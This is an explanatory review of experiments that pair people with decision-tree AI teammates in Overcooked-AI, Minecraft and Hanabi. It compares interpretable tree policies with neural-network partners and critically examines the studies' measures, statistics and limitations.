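# Decision-tree teammates in human-AI teaming experiments

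## What the experiments compare and how they measure it

A decision-tree teammate is an AI partner in a cooperative game that chooses its actions using a small decision tree, a handful of yes/no questions about the game in which each chain of answers ends in an action. Researchers in human-AI teaming, the study of people and AI systems working on a joint task, build these partners because a person can read the whole tree. Most AI game partners are neural networks, and a player can't tell what a network will do next by reading its numerical weights. In a typical experiment, a person plays several rounds with a partner and, depending on the condition, sees the partner's tree, sees and edits it, or sees no tree. The experimenters then compare team scores, what people understood, and how they rated the partner.

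Two papers from overlapping groups at Georgia Tech and MIT Lincoln Laboratory supply much of the evidence. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) had people build a house in Minecraft with a partner whose decision tree appeared on the screen. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a cooking game and let some participants rewrite the tree. The samples are small, with 48 and 30 people in the two Minecraft experiments and 50 in the cooking experiment.

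### A policy that a person can read

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A tree policy is a decision tree in which yes/no tests on the game state lead to a leaf, which gives an action or a probability for each action.

Suppose a counter divides a kitchen in two. The AI partner's side has the onions and the clean dishes, and the person's side has one pot and the serving window, so the partner can help only by passing things across. Two tests and three leaves are enough for a workable partner:

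```
Is the partner holding something?
  yes -> put it on the counter
  no  -> Does any pot still need an onion?
           yes -> get an onion (90%) or get a dish (10%)
           no  -> get a dish
```

For example, if the partner's hands are empty and the pot contains two of the three onions it needs, the answer to the top test is no, so the program moves to the test about the pot. The answer to that test is yes because the pot still needs an onion. The program then picks an action at random using the probabilities at that leaf, which give the partner a 90% chance of going to get an onion. Once the partner has the onion, the answer to the top test becomes yes, and the partner puts the onion on the counter for the person to collect.

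The tree is invented, but its size and the kinds of tests and actions it uses are realistic. The soup-cooking partner in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests what each player holds and whether any pot has room, and its actions include picking up an onion and placing an object on the counter. The partner in the 2024 study by Paleja and colleagues chose its actions based on 13 yes/no features covering the players' hands, the pots and the counters. After the researchers pruned the redundant branches, its tree had two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other.

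"Get an onion" is a macro-action, a multi-step action treated as one choice. A route-planning program breaks it into single steps and recalculates the route at every tick of the game clock. Macro-actions keep the tree small because it doesn't need tests for walls and positions. The drawback is that the tree shows a reader what the partner will fetch but not which way it will walk.

Reading the example tree also reveals a flaw. While a full pot cooks, no pot needs an onion, so the partner keeps fetching dishes and putting them down, and the surplus dishes take up counter space that the next onions will need. Someone who has read the tree knows this before the round starts, while someone who only watches would find out after a few dishes. Someone who can edit the tree could add a test for a dish already on the counter.

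A tree of this kind is the policy itself, and Paleja and colleagues stress that theirs is the model that training produced, not a simplified summary made afterwards. A player therefore need not worry that the explanation misdescribes the partner, but may still be unsure of the partner's next move when a leaf gives only the probabilities of different actions. A black-box partner, by contrast, is an AI teammate whose policy the person cannot inspect, either because it is a neural network or because the experimenters hide its tree.

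### The cooking game

Most of the later experiments use Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial game *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a test of coordination. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At each timestep, a cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or interacts with what is in front of it. To make a soup, the team puts three onions in a pot, one at a time, and waits 20 timesteps while it cooks. A cook then fetches a dish, fills it from the pot and carries it to the serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points, and both players receive the same reward. The team tries to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out.

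Later studies changed the recipe, scoring and timing. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) had players make tomato soup. In one of the two kitchens in the 2024 study, a dish earned 60 points, useful steps such as putting an ingredient in a pot earned a few more, and a round lasted 200 timesteps, compared with 400 in Carroll and colleagues' study. Raw scores from different papers are therefore not comparable. Paleja and colleagues also made both players move simultaneously, so that a partner could not raise the score by acting faster than a human can.

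*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes two levels of coordination in this game. The players have to divide the work, so that they don't each fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking, and they have to keep out of each other's way. In the version used in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and Liu, 2024), if two players try to enter the same square, neither moves.

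When players share a score, a partner who plays worse than expected hurts them both, whereas in a competitive game an opponent who does so gives the other player an advantage. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen in which one soup is ready and another pot is only partly full. The best division of labour is for the person to add an onion while the AI partner serves the finished soup. But the person is standing close to the dishes and probably means to serve it. An AI partner that expects perfect play also goes to get a dish, so nobody adds the onion.

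How much the players need each other depends on the layout. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts. Cramped Room is so tight that the players easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they must move around a loop without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player's position makes a different job quicker. In Counter Circuit, either player can carry onions the long way round, but passing them over the counter is faster. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so neither can serve a soup alone. The 2024 study used a Forced Coordination kitchen and a new one, Optional Collaboration, where each player can work independently but a soup of mixed onions and tomatoes earns 50 points, compared with 30 for a single-ingredient soup.

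Differences between layouts affect what a team score measures. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, and paired them with four kinds of neural-network partner. They counted how often one player's action enabled a useful later action by the other, such as when one player left an onion on the counter and the other cooked it. The correlation between this count and the team score was 0.81 in the Forced Coordination layout and 0.19 in Counter Circuit.

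The high figure is partly a result of the layout, since no soup can leave a Forced Coordination kitchen without a hand-off. The low figure is more informative because, where cooperation is optional, a good score can come from partners working separately or from a person who has learned to work around an unhelpful partner. In Counter Circuit, the AI partners failed to take up between 70 and 98 percent of the hand-offs that people started. Biswas and colleagues tested only one layout of each kind, so the exact numbers may not apply to other kitchens.

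### Measuring what the person understands

A mental model is a person's idea of what their partner will do and why. Everyone who plays with a partner forms one by watching, whether or not they are shown the partner's decision tree. The argument for showing the tree is that watching is slow and distracts people from their own work. In research on human teams, a shared mental model means that the members have the same expectations about the team's strategy and who does what.

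In the Minecraft study, Paleja and colleagues measured understanding as situational awareness, using a three-level scheme from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Level 1 is perceiving the current state, level 2 is understanding the partner's decisions, and level 3 is predicting what comes next. In the example kitchen, a person at level 1 sees that the pot is full and the partner's hands are empty. At level 2, they understand that the partner is walking to the dishes because no pot needs an onion. At level 3, they expect a second dish to follow the first and go to clear the counter.

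The usual test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter stops the game at a random moment, blanks the screen and asks factual questions. The Minecraft study used three multiple-choice questions for each level. They covered what the partner was doing at that moment, which features of the game its policy took into account, and what it would do next or in a different situation. Each question had two to four possible answers, so random guessing would be right between a quarter and half of the time.

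Stopping a game to ask questions disturbs the play, so Paleja and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, participants watched about ten minutes of gameplay per condition, stopping every two minutes to answer questions. In the other, participants played without interruption and the experimenters timed how long the team took to finish the house. No participant has both an awareness score and a building time from the same session, so the data can't show whether the people who understood their partner best also worked best with it. The 2024 study used scores and questionnaires but not a SAGAT.

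Four questionnaires recur:

- NASA-TLX measures the workload of the task.
- The Human-Robot Collaborative Fluency Assessment covers how fluently the team worked, how much the agent contributed, trust, the agent's good traits as a teammate, and whether the team seemed to improve.
- Godspeed records impressions of the agent, in the Minecraft study its likability and intelligence.
- Inclusion of Other in the Self measures how close the person feels to the partner.

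The timing of these forms affects what they measure. In the 2024 study, people filled in the workload form after every round. Those who could edit the tree filled in the form after editing, so their answers may include the effort of programming the partner as well as cooking with it. People filled in the other three forms once per kitchen, after four rounds. They already knew how the games had gone, so a good rating may reflect a good result more than any quality of the partner.

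### Three comparisons that answer different questions

These experiments can vary what the person sees, what the person is allowed to change, or which kind of partner the person gets. The 2024 study varied all three at once, with five groups of ten people, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

The cleanest comparison gives everyone a partner with the same policy but shows that policy to only some of them. In the 2024 study, one group saw the partner's tree between rounds, while another played with the same tree but saw only a transition page. Because the partner was the same, any difference in score must come from the display or from chance. Chance is a serious concern with ten people in a group, because one or two skilled players can move the average.

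The Minecraft study reduced that problem by comparing the conditions within each person. Every participant worked with three identically programmed partners in random order and believed they were three different agents. One came with no explanation, one with a short status phrase, and one with its decision tree.

Each study tests one way of displaying one policy. The Minecraft tree was on the screen during a timed task, so reading it used up building time. The kitchen tree appeared between rounds, so people had to remember it. When a tree has only two leaves, an attentive player may work out the hidden rule by watching a single round, so displaying the tree may add little. A null result with such a tree would be weak evidence about whether displaying a larger one helps.

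Letting people edit the tree makes it harder to tell why their scores change. The fixed-tree and editable-tree groups in the 2024 study began with the same policy, but their partners differed after the first edit. The editor let people build a tree up to four levels deep, with as many as 16 leaves, and set no time limit. If their scores rose, the new tree may have played better. They may also have understood their partner better, since it is hard to edit a tree without studying it, or simply have gained from the extra time spent thinking about the task. Giving the edited trees to another group, with the display hidden, would help separate these explanations. The 2024 study had no such group, so it compares reading and editing the tree with only reading it.

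The tree and the neural network in the 2024 study differed in form, training and strength. The network was trained through fictitious co-play, a method that pairs it with a varied population of simulated players, including weak ones. The tree learned alongside a single simulated teammate. Trained trees have so far been weaker players than networks, and Paleja and colleagues call this difference in strength a confound. For judging how much the choice of partner matters, the hidden tree is a fairer comparison with the network than the visible tree, since the person can't inspect either the hidden tree or the network. If teams with the network outscore teams with a visible tree, seeing the tree may still have helped, but not enough to make up for the tree's weaker play.

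## 2019 to 2021: black-box partners and their limits

The neural-network partner in the 2024 study comes from a line of work that began in 2019, when researchers showed that agents that scored extremely well when paired with each other could play badly with people. Researchers tried to fix this through better training, but players still could not see the agents' policies.

### Why practising with copies fails

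In self-play, an agent learns by playing many games with copies of itself. Self-play had produced programs that could compete with human experts at Go and StarCraft. But cooperative games often have several good solutions, and the players have to choose the same one. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, for example, both cooks can walk clockwise or both can walk anticlockwise. Two copies of one network settle on a direction during training, so the agent gets little practice with a partner who goes the other way.

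Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with people. In Coordination Ring, the agents kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the agents used only the top one. If the person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one.

A larger group of training partners doesn't solve the problem if they all learn together. Carroll and colleagues also tried population-based training, in which three agents practised in every pairing and the program repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of a better one. These agents had the same kinds of trouble with people. A likely reason, which Strouse and colleagues give in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, is that agents that share a reward and train together tend to end up playing the same way.

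### Training with a copy of human play

Carroll and colleagues' answer was to give the agent a practice partner that behaved roughly like a person. They trained a separate agent for each of their five layouts, as follows:

1. They recorded pairs of people playing the game online. After discarding incomplete and very low-scoring games, they had between 12 and 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long.
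2. They divided the games into two sets and trained a small network on each to predict what the human player would do next, a technique called behaviour cloning. The network received 64 hand-designed features, such as the position of the nearest onion, and gave a probability for each of the six possible actions. One clone became the practice partner. The researchers kept the other as a stand-in for a person in later tests.
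3. They put the practice clone in the kitchen as the second cook, with its policy fixed, and trained a new agent beside it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network towards actions that earn more reward.
4. In most layouts, an agent that started out with a competent clone let the clone do all the work. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. They skipped this in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score without the other.

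In simulation, the clone-trained agents did much better with the human stand-in than the self-play agents did, but the difference was smaller with real people. Carroll and colleagues had 60 participants each play all five layouts with one type of agent. Teams with the clone-trained agent scored higher overall than teams with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). The clone-trained agent was ahead in three layouts and roughly level with the better of its rivals in the other two.

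That analysis leaves out 41 games that the researchers judged broken or uncooperative, such as those in which the person mostly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. They removed similar numbers from each group before calculating the results. But with every game included, the advantage over self-play has a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the advantage over population-based training remains significant.

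Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because people adapted. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving area, even when a person was in the way. People could learn to keep that route clear, but the simulated stand-in could not. On this account, participants were forming mental models of a black-box partner by watching it, which is the process that a visible tree is meant to speed up.

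The clones were also very poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two layouts where passing items across a counter matters most. Training with them therefore does little to prepare an agent for a person who tries to pass it an ingredient.

### Fictitious co-play

The clone may have helped for a reason that had little to do with human behaviour. Its actions were more random than a self-play agent's, so the new agent encountered a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but accepted that training on a sufficiently wide range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

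Fictitious co-play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, gets that variety without any human games. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because the agents never played together, they could develop different habits, such as walking round the ring in opposite directions. The researchers then kept three of the copies saved during each agent's training: the untrained network, a version that earned about half the final reward, and the fully trained version. This produced 96 practice partners, ranging in skill from random play to expert.

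They then fixed the policies of all 96 partners and trained a new agent with them, choosing one at random for each game. Since the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

The weaker partners were essential. Strouse and colleagues compared the agent in simulation with a version trained with only the 32 fully trained players. The table shows the average number of soups each pair delivered in 540 timesteps, across all five layouts.

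| Test partner | All 96 practice partners | Finished players only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-in cloned from human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of separately trained agents mattered less. Starting with four agents instead of 32 still gave 8.4 deliveries with the human stand-in, and starting with 128 gave 10.8.

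Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online to test the agents. Each participant played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners and earned 10 cents for every soup served. After every two games, participants reported which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with the self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents (p < 0.001 in each case). This evidence is stronger than the 2019 study's because every participant played with agents from each training method.

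The comparison with the clone-trained agent is weakened by the clone, which was made from a few games. A better model of human play might have produced a stronger rival to FCP. Strouse and colleagues built their own version of the agent using 12,000 timesteps of human play per layout, where Carroll and colleagues had used 18,000, and they report no noticeable drop in performance from using less data.

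People also preferred the FCP agent, though their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047). Teams with the clone-trained and population-trained agents delivered similar numbers of soups, yet people clearly preferred the clone-trained agent (p = 0.003). One participant wrote that they liked partners who would accept tomatoes and plates from them, and found it difficult when a partner worked independently.

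### Similar scores, different preferences in Hanabi

A study of the card game Hanabi showed a much wider gap between teams' scores and players' preferences. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They build five piles of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. A hint is useful only if both players interpret it the same way.

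*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared two of the strongest Hanabi agents then available. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play is a neural network trained with a method designed to prevent the private codes that self-play agents often develop. Both play very well with copies of themselves, with SmartBot averaging 23.0 points and Other-Play 24.1. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which.

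The researchers found no significant difference in score (p = 0.709). But when participants compared the agents directly, they favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood more. The exception was mental workload, where some participants commented that Other-Play was undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it.

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players were the most negative about Other-Play, while novices rated the two agents about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with a partner whose hints don't follow human habits.

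The sample was small and leaned towards experienced players, and scores varied widely, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the agents were equally good teammates. Participants never saw SmartBot's rules, so their preference was based on how it played. An experiment that compares a visible tree with a neural network therefore has to allow for the possibility that people would like the tree's behaviour without seeing the tree.

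In a larger Hanabi study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of an agent that predict whether people will like it as a teammate. They first measured agents without human players, then compared the measurements with the preferences of 241 people in an experiment. Measures such as the variety of an agent's actions predicted those preferences better than the human-AI team's final score did.

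Researchers have since begun to develop dedicated measures of perceived cooperation. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. They are based on answers from 94 people who played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, two rounds with each, and on data from two other experiments.

### A hand-off that stopped the agent

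Paleja and colleagues returned to the published 2019 agents to argue for partners that people can read and edit. They chose Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a counter in the middle. A person can save a lot of walking by putting onions on the counter for the partner to pick up, and the researchers treated this as the strategy a human would prefer.

When the human player put an ingredient on the counter at the start of the game, the agent stayed in place for about 80% of the remaining episode before putting an onion in the pot. The team scored 0. The researchers then followed the agent's routine, which they had worked out by playing with it repeatedly. Both cooks fetched their own ingredients and walked clockwise round the ring, and the team scored 40, the value of two soups under the standard rules.

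Paleja and colleagues' explanation is that the agent had practised with a model of human play, and that the recorded games may not have included passing over the counter. A player who couldn't see the agent's policy would see only that their partner had stopped moving, and might reasonably keep offering it onions.

The case shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose the layout and both strategies, and they report one score per strategy, neither of which comes from a group of participants. The agent also dates from 2019 and learned from a few games per layout. Biswas and colleagues' later count of ignored hand-offs in Counter Circuit is better evidence that the weakness is common among neural-network partners.

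Paleja and colleagues suspect that FCP encourages a similar independence. A third of its practice partners are untrained networks that act at random, and an agent that has to score alongside one of them must do nearly everything itself. It may then keep working alone when it has a capable partner. This is a conjecture, because Strouse and colleagues measured how much their agents moved and which pots they used but did not count hand-offs. If it is right, the problem has no easy fix, because the FCP agent did far worse when it practiced only with fully trained partners.

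### Partner training since 2021

Self-play, clone training and FCP became the standard baselines, and later researchers mostly worked on what the practice partners in those methods lacked. FCP's partners differ in skill and habit, but they all learned from the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes what can go wrong when a person wants something that the reward doesn't capture. A player who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, but the FCP agent ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The paper's method assumes from the start that people have such biases.

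*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) addresses the problem of players settling on different solutions. Its method, CoMeDi, looks for a set of distinct conventions so that an agent can learn to handle each one. In a test with 25 people in the Coordination Ring layout, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average score for playing with an expert human (p = 0.045). This is a narrow result from a single layout, but it is the layout in which the 2019 agent froze.

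By 2025, some work had shifted from preparing an agent for every kind of partner to letting it adjust during play. *CooT* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to adapt to a new partner from their recent play without retraining. In its human study, each participant plays with seven agents in each of three layouts, whereas participants in the 2019 study met only one type of agent. Other researchers have changed how the agent organises its decisions. The hierarchical agent HA2, also from 2025, chooses a task separately from the movements needed to carry it out.

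## 2021: showing people the partner's tree in Minecraft

In the Hanabi study, people preferred SmartBot without seeing any of its rules. In two Minecraft experiments published the same year, Paleja and colleagues kept the partner's rules the same and varied how much of them people could see. People watched a game in the first experiment and played one in the second.

### A house that only the person can build

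The team has to build a four-level house as quickly as possible. In the supplement to *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues list its parts: 16 birch planks, 18 jungle planks, 16 blocks of andesite, 18 blocks of cobblestone, 10 pieces of fence, 5 stairs, 2 doors and 2 fence gates. These add up to 87 objects, although the reported total is 89. Coloured blocks on the ground show where each part goes.

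The partner can chop two kinds of wood, mine two kinds of stone, and craft planks, sticks, axes and pickaxes, but it can't place anything on the house. After each action, it keeps up to two of each material and one of each tool and puts the rest in a shared chest.

The person can collect materials too, so they often face a choice. If they run out of cobblestone, for example, they can mine more or keep building with the planks and expect the partner to bring stone. Knowing the partner's policy should help them choose.

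In Minecraft, people move freely with a keyboard and mouse, rather than square by square as in Overcooked. They can't send messages to the partner, but a window on their screen always shows the game from the partner's position. An attentive player can see what the partner is doing and where, so an explanation has less to add than it would if the partner were out of sight.

The researchers wrote the partner's policy by hand as two decision trees. Each has a depth of two and four leaves, so two yes/no answers lead to any leaf. One tree infers what the person is doing, such as building, chopping or crafting. The other combines that inference with facts about the game to choose the partner's next macro-action, such as chopping birch wood. Judging by the questions participants later answered, these facts probably include how much wood is in the chest and whether the partner has a pickaxe.

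The inference tree stays the same throughout the game, but the researchers wrote five versions of the action tree, one for each phase of the build. A separate rule switches between them based on resources and progress. Someone reading the current action tree can see how the partner chooses its actions, but not when a different tree will replace it.

Everyone's partner followed the same hand-written policy, so differences in the partner's playing strength could not distort the comparison between displays. The researchers ran a pilot with 30 people and adjusted the thresholds in the trees until the partner was highly collaborative. This tuning probably reduced the number of mistakes that someone reading the tree could foresee and work around.

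### What people learned by watching

In the first experiment, 48 people took part online for about an hour and received $20 each. They watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays, in random order:

- With no explanation, they saw only the views from the human player's and the partner's positions.
- With the status phrase, they also saw the output of each tree in a few words, such as "Human is Building" and "Chop Birch Wood".
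- With the full tree, they saw both decision trees, with the partner's current path through them highlighted.

The game stopped every two minutes for a SAGAT questionnaire, five times per display. Regular stops are easier to anticipate than the random ones SAGAT normally uses, so participants may have paid closer attention just before each stop.

The researchers drew the questions from a larger pool to keep the interruptions short. The table paraphrases one question for each level of situational awareness and compares scores with each explanation to scores without one.

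| Level | Example of a question | Status phrase | Full tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: current state | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2: partner's decisions | True or false: the robot considers the amount of wood in the chest when it makes a decision. | Higher (p < 0.05) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| 3: what comes next | You want the robot to mine cobblestone. What conditions have to hold? | No significant difference reported | Higher (p < 0.05) |

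At level 2, people also scored higher with the tree than with the status phrase (p < 0.05).

Paleja and colleagues conclude from the level 1 result that the two first-person views are enough for people to follow the current state of the game. But the choice of questions may also explain the result. Ten of the 12 level 1 questions in the pool are about counts, such as the number of cobblestone blocks on the house, which neither explanation includes. Only the other two, about what the person and the partner are doing, are answered directly in the status phrase.

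The level 2 questions favour people who saw the tree, because the tree shows the answers. Of the 17 true-or-false questions in the pool, eight ask whether the partner can take a particular action under its current strategy, and nine ask whether it uses a particular fact. The status phrase contains none of the tree's tests, but it names each action as the partner takes it, so viewers can gradually learn what the partner does. The result shows that people can read a small tree and remember what was on it, but not that they could use the information in a game.

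Level 3 questions require more reasoning. One asks what the player should do to get the partner to chop wood when there are already ten pieces in the chest. Someone who remembers the trees can look for a leaf for chopping wood, then trace the path back to the top to see what the player has to be doing for the partner to reach that leaf. If the path requires the player to be crafting, a player who wants more wood can start crafting. Understanding a tree could improve teamwork by giving the player a way to influence a partner that doesn't take orders.

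The improvement at level 3 was modest, however. The reported F(2,94) = 4.01 implies that the choice of display accounts for about 8% of the variation in a person's level 3 scores across displays.

All of these scores come from people who watched the game without playing it. They could give the explanation their full attention, and after the first stop they knew to expect questions about the partner. Someone building a house in the game has to find materials, place blocks and keep track of the design, and must interrupt that work to read the tree. Players would therefore probably learn less from the display than these viewers did.

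This matters for the second experiment. Paleja and colleagues label each display by the levels of awareness it is supposed to produce, but they didn't test the players' awareness. Players who ignored the tree may have understood no more than they would have without it.

### Who built faster

The researchers recruited 30 people aged 18 to 23 for the second experiment, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each session took about an hour and 45 minutes. It began with a tutorial on collecting, crafting and placing objects, and the researchers dismissed anyone who needed more than ten minutes to finish. Participants then built the whole house alone while the partner stood idle. This taught them the design and let the researchers measure each person's speed.

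Each participant then built the house three more times with the partner, once with each display, in random order. Before each build, they watched a video of about 30 seconds on the display they would see. Each of the two explanations also came with a written tutorial, and the tree's tutorial included questions to check that participants could read a decision tree. Poor results with the tree are therefore unlikely to be due to participants not knowing how to read it.

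The experiment also varied how much of the partner's policy the explanations covered. For 15 people, the explanations covered only the partner's choice of action. For the other 15, the explanations also covered the partner's inference about what the person was doing, so they saw two trees in the tree condition and two phrases in the status condition.

The solo build times fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Even the novices had played for at least 20 hours and passed the tutorial.

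The two groups had different results:

- Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with no explanation, and sooner than with the tree (p < 0.05 for each). They did not finish significantly sooner with the tree than with no explanation.
- Experts took longer with explanations than without them (p < 0.05). This result combines the status phrase and the tree, so it doesn't show how much the tree alone slowed them down.
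- Experts whose explanations covered both trees took longer than experts whose explanations covered only the action tree (p < 0.05). Novices showed no significant difference.

Neither group built significantly faster with the tree, even though viewers in the first experiment had learned the most from it. Only the status phrase saved anyone time, although it had taught viewers less about the partner's decisions and hadn't significantly improved their predictions. Either the players with the tree didn't gain the understanding that viewers did, or they gained it but spent more time doing so than it saved them. The data aren't enough to tell which happened.

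The division into experts and novices is also a weakness. The researchers made it after collecting the data, and a different cut-off could have moved some participants from one group to the other. But they based it on a solo build done before anyone saw an explanation, so the displays can't have influenced who counted as an expert. Solo speed also strongly predicted how fast people built with the partner (p < 0.001), so the researchers had good reason to account for it.

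The paper gives separate results for each group but none for all 30 people together. It also reports no direct test of whether explanations affected experts differently from novices, the claim readers are most likely to remember. Such a difference is plausible because the two results go in opposite directions, but a significant result in each of two small groups is weaker evidence than a test of the difference itself.

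Some of the results are close to the threshold for statistical significance. The test statistic for the experts' slowdown was 2.09, and the cutoff was about 2.03. The comparison between one and two trees is even more fragile because it splits 17 experts into two separate groups, so a couple of slow builders in one group could have produced much of the difference.

Practice could also have affected the results, since participants were building the house for the fourth time by their third build with the partner. The researchers randomised the order of the displays, but with six possible orders and only 13 novices, the status phrase could by chance have come late in the session for more novices than the tree did. Nothing in the results indicates that this happened.

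### Overload as an explanation

Paleja and colleagues attribute these results to the attention that explanations require. On their account, novices get useful information from the status phrase at a glance, but the tree takes so much effort to read that it doesn't help them. Experts can already guess what a cooperative partner will do, so any explanation mostly distracts them. The extra slowdown among experts with two trees fits this account, because they had more to read.

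The account is reasonable, but the experiment provides little direct evidence for it. In their abstract, Paleja and colleagues give a p-value for the claim that novices are "susceptible to cognitive overhead". That p-value comes from comparing building times with the status phrase and with the tree, not from a measure of mental effort.

Participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each build. Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference in reported workload between the displays or between the groups with one and two trees. If reading the tree had overloaded people, they might have reported a higher workload with it.

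The lack of a difference doesn't rule out overload. The questionnaire's Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.68, slightly below the 0.7 that researchers commonly look for. Inconsistent answers make a real difference harder to detect, especially with 30 people. The questionnaire also covers the whole build, and most of that work has nothing to do with the explanation.

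A person can also lose time without feeling overloaded. An expert who glances at the tree every few seconds may find the task no harder but still place fewer blocks per minute. "Distraction" would describe this better than "overload". Simplifying the tree would help people who can't take it all in, but distracted people might do better if they could hide it.

Some players may also have used the tree in ways that didn't help. Someone who learns that crafting sends the partner to chop wood might craft for that reason, even when fetching the wood would be quicker. Paleja and colleagues interviewed participants but report only building times and questionnaire results, so the paper doesn't show whether anyone did this or how long people looked at the display. Stopping the clock while people read the tree would be a simple way to test whether reading time was the problem.

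The experts' results also depend on the partner being predictable. Paleja and colleagues suggest that it already behaved much as an expert would expect, since they had tuned it to be collaborative. An expert working with the 2019 Overcooked agent, which stood still when its teammate put an ingredient on the counter, would have had much more to learn from seeing its policy. The Minecraft experiment can't show whether a tree is worth reading when the partner has a strange habit or a serious flaw.

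Paleja and colleagues also note that their results may not apply to teams in which both members can do every job, because the partner in their study could not build. They add that they didn't vary the size of the tree or how much training people received. Each tree had only four leaves, and if that is already too many to read during play, larger trees would presumably be worse. But people worked with the tree for only one build, and practice might have made it quicker to read.

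### Better ratings for the same partner

People gave the partner better ratings when they could see its tree, even though it didn't help them build faster. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so the researchers analysed them together. They used ten scales:

| Result | Scales |
| --- | --- |
| Higher with the tree than with no explanation, all 30 people | Good traits as a teammate, working alliance, closeness, intelligence |
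| Higher with the tree than with no explanation, only among the 15 people whose explanations covered the action tree alone | Trust, improvement |
| No significant difference | Fluency, the partner's contribution, likability, workload |

Closeness was the only measure on which the status phrase did significantly better than no explanation. For trust and improvement, the evidence is narrower than the paper's discussion implies. The significant result comes from half of the participants, but Paleja and colleagues write in the discussion that all users found the partner with the tree more trustworthy.

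The partner used the same policy with every display, so these ratings, unlike SmartBot's in Hanabi, can't reflect a better policy. The partner's behaviour could still vary between builds because it responded to what the person did, but that variation should not consistently favour the tree.

The researchers told participants at the start that the study was about explanations, which is one reason for caution about the ratings. Participants then met three supposedly different agents, two of which came with explanations. Some may have guessed that the researchers hoped for higher ratings for those two, or may have taken a detailed diagram as a sign of a sophisticated agent. The higher intelligence scores are consistent with either possibility, since showing the tree did not make the partner more intelligent.

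The tree made no difference to people's ratings of how fluently the team worked together or how much the partner contributed. These two scales come closest to measuring how well the collaboration went, and the results are consistent with the lack of improvement in building times. A designer who relied on the ratings for trust and intelligence would conclude that the tree had made the team better, even though it made no difference to novices' building times and might have slowed experts down.

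### A larger test of explanation types

The Minecraft experiments involved few people and a single game. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) tested decision trees alongside other kinds of explanation with 286 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Matthew Gombolay of Georgia Tech is an author on both projects, but the tasks are very different.

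Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them. In one, a hiker likes cool weather and has allergies when flowers bloom, and participants chose which season suits her best. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight groups, seven of which also saw an explanation of the agent's suggestion.

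The decision-tree group saw a flow chart with three true-or-false checks leading to the suggested answer. Other groups saw, for example, the probability of each answer or three similar cases with their answers. Another group saw a counterfactual explanation, which described how the scenario would have to change for the second most likely answer to be correct. After five practice questions without explanations, everyone answered 14 more. The agent suggested a wrong answer to five of these so the researchers could see whether people followed bad advice.

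Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the number of correct answers, the time taken, trust in the agent, or how often people accepted its suggestions. People with a decision tree did no better than people with no explanation, which agrees with the Minecraft result for novices. Explanations slowed the Minecraft experts down, but the tree group in this study took no longer to finish.

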